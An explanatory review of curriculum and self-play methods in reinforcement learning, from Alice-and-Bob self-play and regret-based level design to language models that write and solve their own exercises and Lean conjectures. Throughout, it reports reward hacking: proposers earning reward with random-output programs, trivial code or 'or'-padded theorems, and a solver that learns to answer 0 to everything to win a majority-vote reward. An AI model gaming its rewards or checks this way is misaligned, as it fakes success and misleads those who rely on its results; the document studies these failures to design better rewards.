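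The proposed remedy is to have the agent deliberately vary its actions and to discard any coordinate that doesn't respond. With this test, performance stayed close to that of an agent given the real dimensions from the start. But a television that the agent can switch on would probably pass the test.

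## Teachers rewarded for setting goals of the right difficulty

The rewards used in skill discovery don't measure how hard a skill is for the agent, which is one reason the agent can earn them with poses. Other methods choose goals by their difficulty. In most of them, a second learner, the teacher, chooses the goals and earns a reward when they are hard for the student but not too hard. Because the teacher learns from this reward, it will also learn to exploit any flaw in it.

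### Alice acts, and Bob undoes or repeats it

In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) gave one simulated body two controllers, named Alice and Bob. Alice acts first and decides when to stop. In the reverse version, Bob then has to return the world to the state in which Alice started. In the repeat version, the world resets and Bob has to reach the state in which she stopped. Alice sets the goal by acting, so nobody has to define a goal space in advance.

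If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards, apart from a scaling factor, are

R_B = −t_B and R_A = max(0, t_B − t_A)

Alice and Bob share a limit of t_max steps. When Bob fails, his time counts as all the steps Alice left him, t_max − t_A, so she earns t_max − 2t_A, or zero if that is negative.

Suppose the limit is 80 steps. If Alice does something in 5 steps and Bob matches it in 5, she earns nothing, so she gains nothing by setting trivial goals. If Bob fails, she earns 70 for a task that took her 5 steps and 40 for one that took her 20. Her best choice is therefore the quickest task that Bob can't do yet, which tends to be only slightly beyond his ability. The formula also limits how hard the tasks can get, because a task that takes Alice half the episode or more never earns her anything.

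Alice can't set a goal that no action can reach, because she has to reach it herself. But in the reverse version, this only helps if Bob can undo what she did. If Alice knocks a cup off a table in one step and Bob can't put it back, she earns 78 every time. The repeat version has a similar problem when the outcome is random. If Alice switches on a screen that shows one of 50,000 pictures, Bob has to make the same picture appear, so she earns 78 in almost every episode. Sukhbaatar and colleagues restricted the method to worlds that can be reset or are nearly reversible, and none of their experiments included a random screen.

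They also argue that the game should teach Bob the fastest route between any two states, if the world is finite and deterministic and each player's behaviour is the best response to the other's. If Bob were slow on some route, Alice could take the fast route herself and be rewarded for the difference in time, so she would not be playing her best response.

Real training didn't reach this ideal. Alice's reward depends on how hard her tasks are, not on how varied they are, so she gains nothing by setting a second kind of task once she has found one that works. When Alice and Bob controlled a simulated swimming worm, Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that Alice mostly stopped in the same direction from her starting point, and so mostly taught Bob to swim that way. This is a mild form of diversity collapse. The researchers suggested training several Alices that have to behave differently.

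More encouragingly, Alice's tasks gradually came to involve more objects. In a grid world with a light switch, a key and a door, Alice at first touched nothing, then changed one object per episode, and later two and three. An Alice that acted at random never changed more than one object per episode.

### Goals the agent reaches between 10 and 90 percent of the time

In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) replaced Alice with a network that generates goals directly. Their system, Goal GAN, labels a goal as suitable if the agent's success rate on it is between 0.1 and 0.9, which excludes impossible goals and mastered ones. A second network learns to tell suitable goals from unsuitable ones, and the generator learns to produce goals that the second network classifies as suitable. A third of the practice goals come from a store of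 old goals, to prevent forgetting.

The simulated ant learned to reach positions in an open area and in a U-shaped maze. In the open area, the generated goals formed a ring that grew as the ant learned to walk further. Only about 20 percent of the goals were in the band at any time, but the ant still learned almost as fast as when the researchers sampled goals only from the band, which took far more computation. Goal GAN also learned faster than uniform sampling, asymmetric self-play and SAGG-RIAC, the region-splitting method from the robot arm experiments.

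The system estimates success rates too coarsely to apply the limits of 0.1 and 0.9 exactly. Florensa and colleagues usually estimated a goal's success rate from four or fewer attempts, so a goal counted as within the limits if the agent had both succeeded and failed at least once. With four attempts, a goal with a true success rate of 0.98 passes this test 8 percent of the time, and the goal of correctly calling a fair coin toss passes 88 percent of the time.

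Florensa and colleagues assume that if the agent can reach a goal at all, some policy can reach it reliably. They consider this reasonable for practical robotics and note that the method depends on it, because Goal GAN keeps assigning a goal until the agent reaches it consistently. The coin breaks this assumption, so it would never leave the band. The researchers also tried selecting goals by learning progress and got very similar results with the ant. But the ant's goals didn't include anything like a coin, so the similar results are little evidence of how the two rules handle chance.

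### A threshold that rises

In *Learning with AMIGo*, Campero, Raileanu and colleagues (2020) measured a goal's difficulty by the number of steps the student took to reach it. Their teacher picks a tile in a grid world, and the student has to change what is on that tile, for example by standing on it, opening a door or picking up a key. The teacher earns 0.7 if the student succeeds in at least t* steps, and loses 0.3 if the student succeeds sooner or never succeeds. Whenever the student succeeds in more than t* steps ten times in a row, t* rises by one.

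If q is the probability of a slow success, the teacher's average reward is

0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3

An impossible goal and one that the student reaches too quickly both have q = 0 and give the teacher a reward of −0.3. The teacher's reward is highest for a goal that the student always reaches, but slowly. This is an advantage over a rule that seeks a success rate of one half. A goal that takes long enough but then depends on a coin toss gives an average reward of 0.2, while an equally long goal that the student reaches reliably gives 0.7.

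The disadvantage is that a goal can take a long time to reach without being hard. If a tile is 30 steps away down an empty corridor, the teacher can keep earning 0.7 for it until t* passes 30, even if the student mastered it long ago. *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task* (2026) abandoned completion time as a measure of difficulty partly for this reason. Each sub-task has its own minimum time, and a task appears harder when an agent explores before succeeding than when it goes straight to the goal. Long corridors affect Alice's reward less because it subtracts the time she needed herself.

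AMIGo's students also had an outside task, such as finding the key to a locked room, and earned a reward of up to about 1 for completing it. On the three hardest of six tasks, they averaged 0.54, 0.44 and 0.17. The best of six other methods reached 0.23 on the first of these, and none earned anything on the other two. Asymmetric self-play earned nothing on any of the six tasks, although it learned in easier grid worlds. AMIGo's results varied widely, and it solved the hardest task in only one of five runs.

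These scores don't come from the difficulty threshold alone. Campero and colleagues also gave the teacher the reward for the outside task and a bonus for choosing tiles whose contents changed between episodes. Without either one, the agent failed on the four harder tasks. They also tried two smoother versions of the step-based reward. With one, the agent solved only the two easiest tasks, and with the other it solved none. In these versions, the teacher often got stuck proposing goals that earned it mediocre rewards and didn't help with the task.

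### Mazes that nobody can solve

A teacher can also design the environment in which the student practises. In unsupervised environment design, an engineer leaves some features of the environment open, such as the positions of the walls, and the teacher chooses them. Researchers call each finished version a level.

The most obvious way to get hard levels is to reward the teacher when the student fails. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, show that such a teacher tends to wall off the goal. Their alternative, PAIRED, adds a second student, the antagonist, which works with the teacher. The student that the researchers actually want to train is the protagonist. The teacher's reward is an estimate of the protagonist's regret:

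regret ≈ antagonist's return − protagonist's return

Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, minus a small deduction for each step. The table compares the two kinds of teacher on four levels.

| Level | Protagonist's return | Antagonist's return | Reward for a teacher paid for failure | Reward under PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0 |
| Short maze | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
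| Long maze | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Walled-off goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The teacher rewarded for the protagonist's failure gets the same reward from each of the last three levels, but only the level with the walled-off goal is certain to remain unsolved as the protagonist learns. Under PAIRED, that level gives the teacher no more reward than the open room. The short maze gives more reward than the long one because the antagonist finishes it sooner, so the teacher does best with the easiest level that the antagonist solves and the protagonist fails. Once the protagonist learns the short maze, its regret there falls to about zero and the teacher has to build a harder level.

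Dennis and colleagues trained agents that could see only a small area around themselves, then tested them on mazes that people had designed. PAIRED agents solved the Labyrinth maze in 40 percent of trials and the one called Maze in 18 percent. Agents whose teacher was rewarded when they failed solved them in 10 percent and 0 percent of trials, and agents trained on random levels solved neither. These success rates are low, but the agents had never trained on those mazes.

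The gap between the two students' scores equals true regret only if the antagonist plays as well as possible. If a maze is solvable but too hard for the antagonist, both students score zero and the teacher gets no more reward than it would for a walled-off goal. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly objects that an antagonist without a learning signal gives a bad estimate of regret.

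Chance causes the opposite error. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues had both students try each level several times, then subtracted the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best. If a level is just calling a fair coin toss, true regret is zero. But with four attempts, the antagonist makes at least one correct call 94 percent of the time, so the estimated regret averages 0.44, and practice can't lower it. Comparing the two averages would remove this error but bring back the noise.

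### Regret estimates that favour mastered levels

Many later methods dropped the antagonist and estimated regret from the student's own record. Prioritised level replay (PLR) generates random levels, scores them and keeps those with the highest scores for practice. ACCEL also makes small changes to high-scoring levels. Both usually score levels by positive value loss (PVL) or MaxMC. PVL measures how far the student's results exceed its own predictions. MaxMC is the best return the student has ever had on a level minus the return it now predicts.

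Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested whether these scores pick out levels with something left to learn. They collected 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, JaxNav, spread evenly over success rates (p) from 0 to 1. MaxMC did not correlate with p(1−p), the intermediate-difficulty score, and correlated slightly with the success rate. PVL correlated weakly with p(1−p), but so noisily that many solved levels scored as highly as half-learned ones.

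They also looked at the levels each method kept for practice, averaged over training. The table adds their own method, Sampling For Learnability (SFL).

| Levels | Mean p(1−p), at most 0.25 | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kept by PLR with PVL | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Kept by PLR with MaxMC | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Kept by ACCEL with PVL | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Kept by ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| All random levels SFL tried | 0.01 | 0.69 |
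| Selected by SFL | 0.22 | 0.59 |

Little of this practice was useful, which the averages don't show. If the agent had solved every level in the second row 84 percent of the time, the mean p(1−p) would be 0.13. A value of 0.02 means that it nearly always solved most of the levels and hardly ever solved most of the rest.

Rutherford and colleagues suspect poor prediction is the cause. The robot sees only its immediate surroundings, so it can't judge well how an episode will end. Suppose it always solves a level and earns 1, but predicts 0.7. MaxMC then gives the level a score of 0.3, although there is nothing left to learn. Prediction errors tend to raise the scores of levels the robot has already solved, because a level it has never solved has no high past return from which to subtract the prediction.

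SFL runs the current policy on thousands of random levels and keeps those with the highest p(1−p), where p is the success rate, rather than estimating regret. To compare methods, Rutherford and colleagues sampled 10,000 solvable levels, found those on which each trained agent did worst, and retested it on them. SFL did best on these levels in all four domains. Averaged over all levels, the methods were much closer, because most agents solved most levels. SFL's advantage is therefore mainly in robustness. It also needs many extra trial runs, which are quick in a fast simulator but would not be on a physical robot.

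Another comparison shows that the problem in JaxNav was the estimates of regret, not regret itself. The researchers scored levels by 1−p but allowed only solvable levels, which comes close to true regret, and this performed as well as SFL. The same score did badly when they also allowed unsolvable levels, because it favoured them. Regret works well here if somebody can identify the solvable levels in advance.

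### Regret that practice can't reduce

Even a teacher that calculates regret exactly can keep choosing tasks the agent can't learn from. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes, one with the goal on the left and one with it on the right. The agent can't see which maze it is in. It gets a reward of 1 for the correct side and −1 for the wrong one, so guessing averages 0. An agent that knew the maze would get 1, so the regret is 1 in both mazes, and practice can't reduce it. The reward in ordinary mazes is at most 0.9, so their regret is never more than 0.9. A teacher that maximises regret will eventually show the agent only T-mazes, even if the agent still can't solve ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

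The regret from guessing a coin toss depends on what counts as a level. If the toss happens within a level, no policy can average more than 0.5, so regret is zero. If the teacher picks heads or tails beforehand and hides the choice, heads and tails are separate levels. The best policy for the heads level always calls heads and scores 1, so an agent that guesses has a regret of 0.5 on each level.

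In the experiment closest to the coin, the agent had to pull the correct lever out of 64. The teacher could show the answer or hide it, and rewards were ten times as large when it was hidden. Guessing a hidden answer therefore had a regret of about 19.7, while regret with a visible answer couldn't exceed 2. An agent whose teacher used exact regret practised almost only with hidden answers. It guessed right about one time in 64, the best possible rate, but it also failed when the answer was visible.

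The proposed remedy, ReMiDi, trains on the highest-regret levels for a while, then sets them aside along with any levels that look the same to the agent. It repeats this with the remaining levels, without changing how the agent has learned to act in the earlier ones. ReMiDi solved the lever game perfectly when the answer was visible. In a test where a simulated ant could face either walking levels or levels with a hidden correct action, ReMiDi scored 257 for walking, compared with −50 for ordinary regret-based training.

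This is good evidence that the trap exists, but Beukman and colleagues built these environments to contain it and acknowledge that it hadn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. In those benchmarks, a single policy could often do well on every level, which leaves no irreducible regret. That is probably also why near-exact regret did so well in JaxNav. ReMiDi also requires knowing which experiences could occur in which levels. The researchers could calculate this in their small environments, but a designer often can't.

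### What p(1−p) still misses

SFL avoids errors in estimating regret, but it can still select goals decided by a coin flip. Rutherford and colleagues justify p(1−p) as the chance of a useful success, p, multiplied by the most the agent can still improve, 1−p. For a coin flip, 1−p is 0.5, but the agent can't improve at all.

SFL's ranking could make this worse than sampling in proportion to the scores would. In JaxNav, SFL tested 5,000 random levels at a time, kept the 100 with the highest scores and trained only on those. If a coin toss decided the outcome of 2 percent of the random levels, those 100 levels would have the highest possible true score, 0.25. They could eventually fill nearly all of the 100 places as the agent mastered the other levels. Rutherford and colleagues say that SFL applies only to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure, so their results don't suffer from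 this problem. For tasks with graded rewards, they suggest using the variance of the reward over repeated attempts, which would also be high for a lottery.

If the teacher fixes the side of the coin in advance, the scores depend on how the agent guesses. An agent that guesses at random has p = 0.5 on both the heads level and the tails level, so both get the maximum score. An agent that always calls heads has p = 1 on the heads level and p = 0 on the tails level, so both score zero and SFL drops them.

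Researchers have nevertheless adopted the formula widely. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) describes it as a prevailing alternative to regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses it to choose levels and cites the *No Regrets* findings as the reason. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) treats it as a standard measure of how much an agent could learn from a level. Work on regret also continues, and *TRACED* (2025) proposes a new way to approximate it.

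Other recent papers criticize p(1−p) for reasons unrelated to chance. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that it doesn't measure novelty or diversity, so a teacher could earn the maximum reward with a hundred versions of one task. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) warns that if success rates are predicted instead of measured, a predictor that can't distinguish very easy questions from very hard ones may give them all a success rate near one half.

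*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* criticizes scoring levels by p(1−p) because the score is zero for every level the agent has never solved, including hard levels it could learn. Its method trains a classifier to predict which settings are feasible and uses the prediction to estimate the best achievable return in the regret formula. This could help a teacher distinguish a hard maze from one whose goal is walled off. It would not by itself rule out the goal of calling a coin toss, because a correct call is feasible on any toss.

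## Language models that write their own exercises, with and without a check on the answers

A language model can be both teacher and student, writing exercises as the proposer and trying to answer them as the solver. In the mazes and grid worlds, the simulator recorded whether the student had reached the goal. An exercise in words or code has no such built-in test, so the system needs another way to decide which answers are correct.

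### Programs with a known output

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had a model write short Python programs as exercises. In the simplest kind, the proposer writes a program and an input, a Python interpreter runs the program and records the output, and the solver must predict that output without running anything. In the other two kinds, the solver must find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. The interpreter can check the answers to all three kinds. A reward based on this check is grounded, meaning it depends on something outside the model's own judgment.

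The proposer's reward follows the 1 − p rule for the hardest partly solved goals, where p is now the solver's success rate on an exercise. The reward is zero if the solver always or never succeeds. This rule overrates chance. The solver would guess a random digit correctly one time in ten, so the proposer would earn 0.9 for a program that prints one. Zhao and colleagues therefore run every program twice and reject it if the outputs differ, in which case the proposer loses 1 point. Two random digits match one time in ten, so the proposer now earns on average about 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.81 for this program.

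The researchers supplied only one program, which returns its input unchanged. Starting from that program, a coding model with 7 billion parameters raised its average score on coding and maths benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4 percent. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6 percent. Most of the gain was in maths, although all the exercises were programs.

Learning to propose exercises contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues let a related model propose exercises but trained it only to solve them, its score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. The score fell more, to 43.8, when they stopped showing the proposer its earlier exercises and asking it for different ones.

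In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) changed the reward to 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the solver's success rate, and still gave zero for exercises that the solver always or never gets right. An exercise solved in one of eight attempts then earns 0.25 instead of 0.875, and one solved in four of eight earns 1 instead of 0.5. The change lowered final validation accuracy by 2 percent and hardly affected how fast the model's outputs lost variety. They tested only small models in this one system, but the result is consistent with the small effect of training the proposer at all. Much longer runs give a proposer more time to exploit a difficulty reward, as a theorem prover later did.

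The proposer also wrote trivial exercises. Zhao and colleagues tried to get harder programs by asking it to build new programs on earlier ones, so that f would do something further with the result of g(x). The proposer often wrote an f that only returned g(x), which met the request but added no difficulty, and the researchers dropped the idea.

### The most popular answer as the answer key

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains on maths problems in ordinary language, which an interpreter can't check. One copy of a model proposes the problems, and another copy answers each one ten times. The most common answer counts as correct. An earlier paper, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), had used such majority votes as rewards, on the grounds that the majority answer is usually more likely to be right than a single attempt.

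The proposer earns 1 − 2|p̂ − 0.5| for each question, where p̂ is the share of the solver's ten answers that match the majority answer. It receives a penalty if the question's wording resembles others in the batch. The solver then trains on the questions for which three to seven of its ten answers matched the majority.

The formula looks like the one Chae and colleagues tested, but p̂ measures agreement among the solver's answers instead of success. The answers can split evenly because a maths question is hard, or because it has two plausible readings or lacks information. The proposer earns the maximum reward in each case, so it can be rewarded as much for a badly written question as for a hard one.

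Huang and colleagues checked how often the majority answer was right by having stronger models solve samples of the questions. The table shows the results for a 4-billion-parameter solver, which scored 42.6 on the maths benchmarks before training.

| Round | Labels correct, judged by GPT-4o | Labels correct, judged by Gemini | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
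| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | not measured | 42.2% | 46.5 |

The judges also make mistakes and saw different samples, so the exact levels are uncertain, but both found a steep decline. This is partly because the proposer wrote harder questions, as intended. R-Zero rewards it little for easy questions and most for those on which only half of the solver's answers agree. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder.

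The solver performed best in round 3, when only about half its labels were correct. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after round 1, when 70.6 percent of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues conclude that wrong labels can't be the only cause of the decline, and suspect that training on self-written data also narrows what the model produces. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar pattern in two maths models trained on their own labels. The models gained 3.2 and 5.3 points by the third round, then improved little or got worse in further rounds.

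A model can learn from labels that are wrong half the time, and Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) give a good explanation of why in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training update combines many questions, and a question's own label accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's answer to it, so unrelated errors mostly cancel out. When they flipped up to 30 percent of correct labels at random, the update still pointed in the same direction. When they flipped the same share by a common rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, it no longer did.

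The experiment used existing maths problems, so it had no proposer choosing the questions. A proposer might come to favour one type of question that the solver keeps getting wrong in the same way, and those errors would accumulate.

The most extreme shared error is giving the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that trained on science questions with majority-vote rewards and learned to always answer 0. In one case it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. All its attempts agreed, so it earned the full reward.

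Training a model on its own majority answers can also fail because of ordinary mistakes. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model trained on competition problems for which its majority answer was nearly always wrong. Agreement among its answers rose towards 100 percent while its validation accuracy fell to zero.

R-Zero scored 49.9 on maths and Absolute Zero scored 46.4 when Huang and colleagues compared them using the same 4-billion-parameter model. R-Zero had trained on maths and Absolute Zero on programming, so the comparison provides little evidence about the value of checking answers.

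### Seven versions of one loop

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the check by varying it within one system. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote Python programs and predicted their output, as in Absolute Zero, and the researchers changed three settings.

The first is the solver's reward, which is either grounded or based on agreement. With a grounded reward, an answer has to match the program's real output. With an agreement reward, the solver answers 16 times, and each answer's reward is the fraction of the 16 that match it. If 12 attempts give the same wrong answer, each of them gets 0.75.

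The second is how the system measures the solver's success rate, p, when it rewards the proposer. It compares the solver's answers with either the program's real output or the output the proposer claimed the program would produce. The proposer's reward is 1 − p in both cases.

The third is the data gate, a filter that admits self-written tasks to the training pool only if their programs run and give the same output twice. When the gate is off, any task the system can parse enters the pool.

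Pu and colleagues tested seven of the eight combinations, all except the gated one that pairs a grounded solver with a proposer scored on its own claims. They repeated all seven tests in a toy language that has only arithmetic and comparisons on whole numbers.

| Gate | Proposer scored against | Solver's reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
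| On | real output | grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | real output | agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | own claim | agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | real output | grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | own claim | grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | real output | agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | own claim | agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, even a solver that never saw a correct answer during training improved almost as much as a grounded one, as long as the gate was in place. Every version trained without the gate ended up far worse than the untrained model.

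### Two ways to collapse

The solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed as the science model did. Within about 200 training steps, their answers agreed almost completely and were almost always wrong. Pu and colleagues point out that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, so bad programs give the solver more reward than good ones. When a program has a definite output, the model's most common answer is presumably right often enough that rewarding agreement improves its answers.

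Grounded solvers collapsed because the proposer wrote programs whose recorded output nobody could predict from the code. A Python program can print a set of words in a different order each time it runs, for example. Other programs depend on how the computer displays decimals, or change something outside the program. As the pool fills with such programs, the solver's reward becomes uninformative. The proposer is rewarded for writing them, which makes this a version of the noisy TV problem.

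The proposer's reward probably made this worse. Pu and colleagues used 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate, so the proposer gets the maximum reward of 1 for a program whose output the solver never predicts correctly. In Absolute Zero, it would get nothing for that program. An ungated Absolute Zero might therefore collapse more slowly, but it would still be at risk, since the proposer could get 0.9 for a program that prints a random digit.

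The toy language tests this explanation because each of its programs has exactly one output. Without a gate, the grounded solvers stayed close to their starting accuracy of 0.53, while those trained on agreement still got worse. Random output is therefore necessary for grounded solvers to collapse, but not for solvers trained on agreement.

This result also limits the paper's main claim that no reward is enough without a gate. The claim held in Python, but in the toy language a grounded reward was enough to prevent collapse, because the language cannot express a random program. It is unclear whether the gate helped the grounded solver learn in the toy language. The solver scored 0.58 without the gate and 0.61 with it, but the test had 150 problems, giving a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference is too small to distinguish from noise.

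The claim that a strict gate is enough for any reward is also uncertain. The science model that answered 0 to everything had trained on questions with proper answers, but it was at step 846, while the runs by Pu and colleagues lasted at most 700 steps. A clean pool of questions may only delay collapse when the solver is rewarded for agreement.

Even without randomness, a grounded reward can fail if it gives partial credit. In one experiment in *PhysEvolve* (2026), a model predicted how simulated objects would move and earned more reward the closer its predictions were. On one type of task, it averaged a reward of 0.373 over 100 rounds without a single exact answer. It often just gave an object's initial velocity as its prediction.

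### A better-informed proposer can make things worse

Without the gate, pairing an agreement-based solver with a grounded proposer led to a faster collapse than pairing it with a proposer that relied on its own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to the grounded proposer's cleaner and more sharply defined programs, which make it easier for the solver's attempts to agree on an answer, right or wrong.

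This explanation is hard to reconcile with their other observation that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks. The effect is also limited to speed, since both versions ended near zero. In the toy language, the solver with the grounded proposer finished ahead, at 0.38 compared with 0.18. The paradox is a reasonable warning against grounding only one of the two roles, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the gate.

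### How much can the gate let through?

A real filter will make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also varied how many failing programs got through. They admitted each failing program with probability ε, called the leak rate, and tried seven values from 0 to 1. The solver was rewarded for agreement, and the proposer relied on its own claims.

At a leak rate of 5 percent, accuracy on test programs fell only from 0.674 to 0.668, but the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on the training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20 percent, then fell to 0.004 at 40 percent. This drop did not show in an average over several kinds of test, which was 0.329 at 40 percent, slightly above its starting value of 0.313.

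In another run, the researchers kept the gate closed for 150 steps, then set the leak rate to 5 percent. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the gate stayed closed. They take this as evidence against relaxing the gate later in training. Strangely, though, the same leak did almost no harm when it was present from the start. Results may vary a lot between runs, and if so, the threshold between 20 and 40 percent is only approximate too.

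The gate kept noise out of the pool, but the proposer was still running out of useful problems. With the gate fully closed, fewer than 1 percent of the proposer's programs entered the pool late in training, mainly because few were of a suitable difficulty for the solver. In the fully grounded version, accuracy rose quickly for 160 steps, then more slowly until about step 440 as the solver practised on stored programs, and then stopped rising.

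### Problems that repeat

Proposers without an interpreter run out of new questions even sooner. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, trained R-Zero for five rounds and found that most of the loss of diversity happened between the first and the second. R-Zero already penalises similar wording, but the proposer can avoid the penalty by changing the names and objects in a familiar template. Measures based on wording therefore showed no change, even though measures based on meaning showed that the questions had stopped developing.

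One remedy is to restrict the proposer's vocabulary. Before each batch of questions, the system randomly blocks the proposer from using about 15 or 25 percent of all tokens (words or pieces of words), except those needed for formatting. If a template that the proposer often repeats depends on 20 particular tokens, the chance that all of them remain available when 25 percent are blocked is 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent. The proposer can work around any blocked token, but it can't settle on one substitute because the next batch blocks a different set.

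After five rounds, ordinary R-Zero training had raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on six maths benchmarks only from 38.9 to 39.4 percent. With a quarter of the vocabulary removed, the score reached 43.8 percent. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 39.3 percent with 15 percent of the vocabulary removed and 38.3 percent with the full vocabulary, a difference too small to mean much given the spread between runs. Removing 25 percent lowered its score to 36.5 percent, perhaps because a smaller model has fewer ways to rephrase.

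The extra variety came with somewhat lower accuracy. In the last round, 32 percent of the 8-billion-parameter proposer's stated answers were correct with dropout, compared with 38 percent without it. But more of its questions were at a suitable difficulty with dropout, so it still produced twice as many correct, usable problems (325 compared with 163).

Dineen and colleagues also tested more cleanly whether variety itself helps. They kept only the problems whose answers a stronger model confirmed, then trained one fresh 4-billion-parameter model on the dropout problems and another on the ordinary ones. The first scored 41.3 and the second 38.2.

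Vocabulary dropout doesn't help the system detect faulty problems. In one example, Sophie buys 126 seeds, plants 34 on Saturday and 58 on Sunday, and the solver must work out how many are left. The proposer's answer was 92, which omits the seeds planted on Sunday. All ten solver attempts correctly gave 34. Dineen and colleagues report that problems like this earned the proposer the top reward because no attempt matched its wrong answer. Their published formula compares the attempts only with each other and would give this problem zero, so these cases must have been scored differently. Under either scoring method, the system can't use disagreement alone to distinguish a hard problem from a faulty one.

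Another way to get more variety is to add outside examples. Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 requests each and measured variety with the Vendi score, roughly the number of distinct kinds in a set. Without examples, the most varied model, DeepSeek-V4, scored 12.0. Prompting with a whole collection of existing instructions raised the score to 29.1, while the collection itself scored 20.0. They didn't test whether training on the more varied requests produced a better solver.

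## A theorem prover that invents its own conjectures

Models that write exercises in words or Python can go wrong because the majority answer is wrong or because a program's output is unpredictable. Neither can happen in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a computer checks every step of a proof and accepts only correct proofs. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that the goals can still degenerate if training goes on long enough.

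The goal was for a model to prove as many as possible of 3,323 fixed target theorems, which ranged from school exercises to undergraduate mathematics. The set excluded theorems that existing provers could easily prove, as well as most false ones. The solver was DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that could already write Lean proofs. It made eight attempts at every target in each round, and the main run lasted about 200 rounds.

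Ordinary reinforcement learning gets stuck on such a set because the solver gets no reward to learn from on theorems it never proves. Bailey and colleagues therefore used a second copy of the model as a proposer, called the conjecturer. It reads each target the solver hasn't proved and writes a simpler theorem that should help prove it. The solver attempts both the targets and the conjectures, and trains on its correct proofs, except those of theorems it proves more than half the time.

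### Difficulty multiplied by a guide's score

The conjecturer's reward has two factors:

R = R_solve × R_guide

The first is a version of the 1 − p rule, where p is the share of the solver's eight attempts that succeed:

R_solve = 1 − p if p > 0 and p is not in the top 30 percent of the batch, else 0

The second comes from a third copy of the model, the guide, which compares the conjecture with its target. The guide rates the conjecture's relevance from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4. It also gives a redundancy mark of 1 if the conjecture has premises it doesn't need, and 0 otherwise. Then

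R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)) if complexity ≤ 2, else 0

Suppose the solver proves one conjecture in four of eight attempts and another in one of eight. The first would earn 0.5 and the second 0.875 if only difficulty counted. If the first is a single clear statement with a relevance of 4 and no redundant premises, the guide gives it 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, and its final score is 0.5 × 7 = 3.5. If the second ends in four unrelated alternatives joined by "or", its complexity is 4, so it earns nothing.

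### Correct, provable and useless

Without the guide, the conjecturer's reward was R_solve alone. After about 4 million proof attempts, it began to produce many more theorems that the solver could train on, but they were long and convoluted. Over 80 percent of them had conclusions with "or" clauses, compared with under 10 percent of the targets. The conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver had more training data than in the full system but proved fewer targets.

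Bailey and colleagues don't trace why the reward favoured "or", but one possible reason is that proving "A or B" requires proving only one of the two. If a conclusion lists eight alternatives and only one is provable, a solver that picks one at random succeeds one time in eight. The reward is then 0.875, even if the provable alternative is trivial. With two alternatives, it would be 0.5. Adding alternatives can therefore raise the reward without adding any interesting mathematics.

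These conjectures are degenerate goals, even though they are true, the solver can prove them, and their measured difficulty is accurate. The data gate that prevented collapse in the Python experiments would admit them all. But they did much less harm than the collapse did in those experiments, because a correct proof of a pointless theorem wastes practice without teaching the solver anything false.

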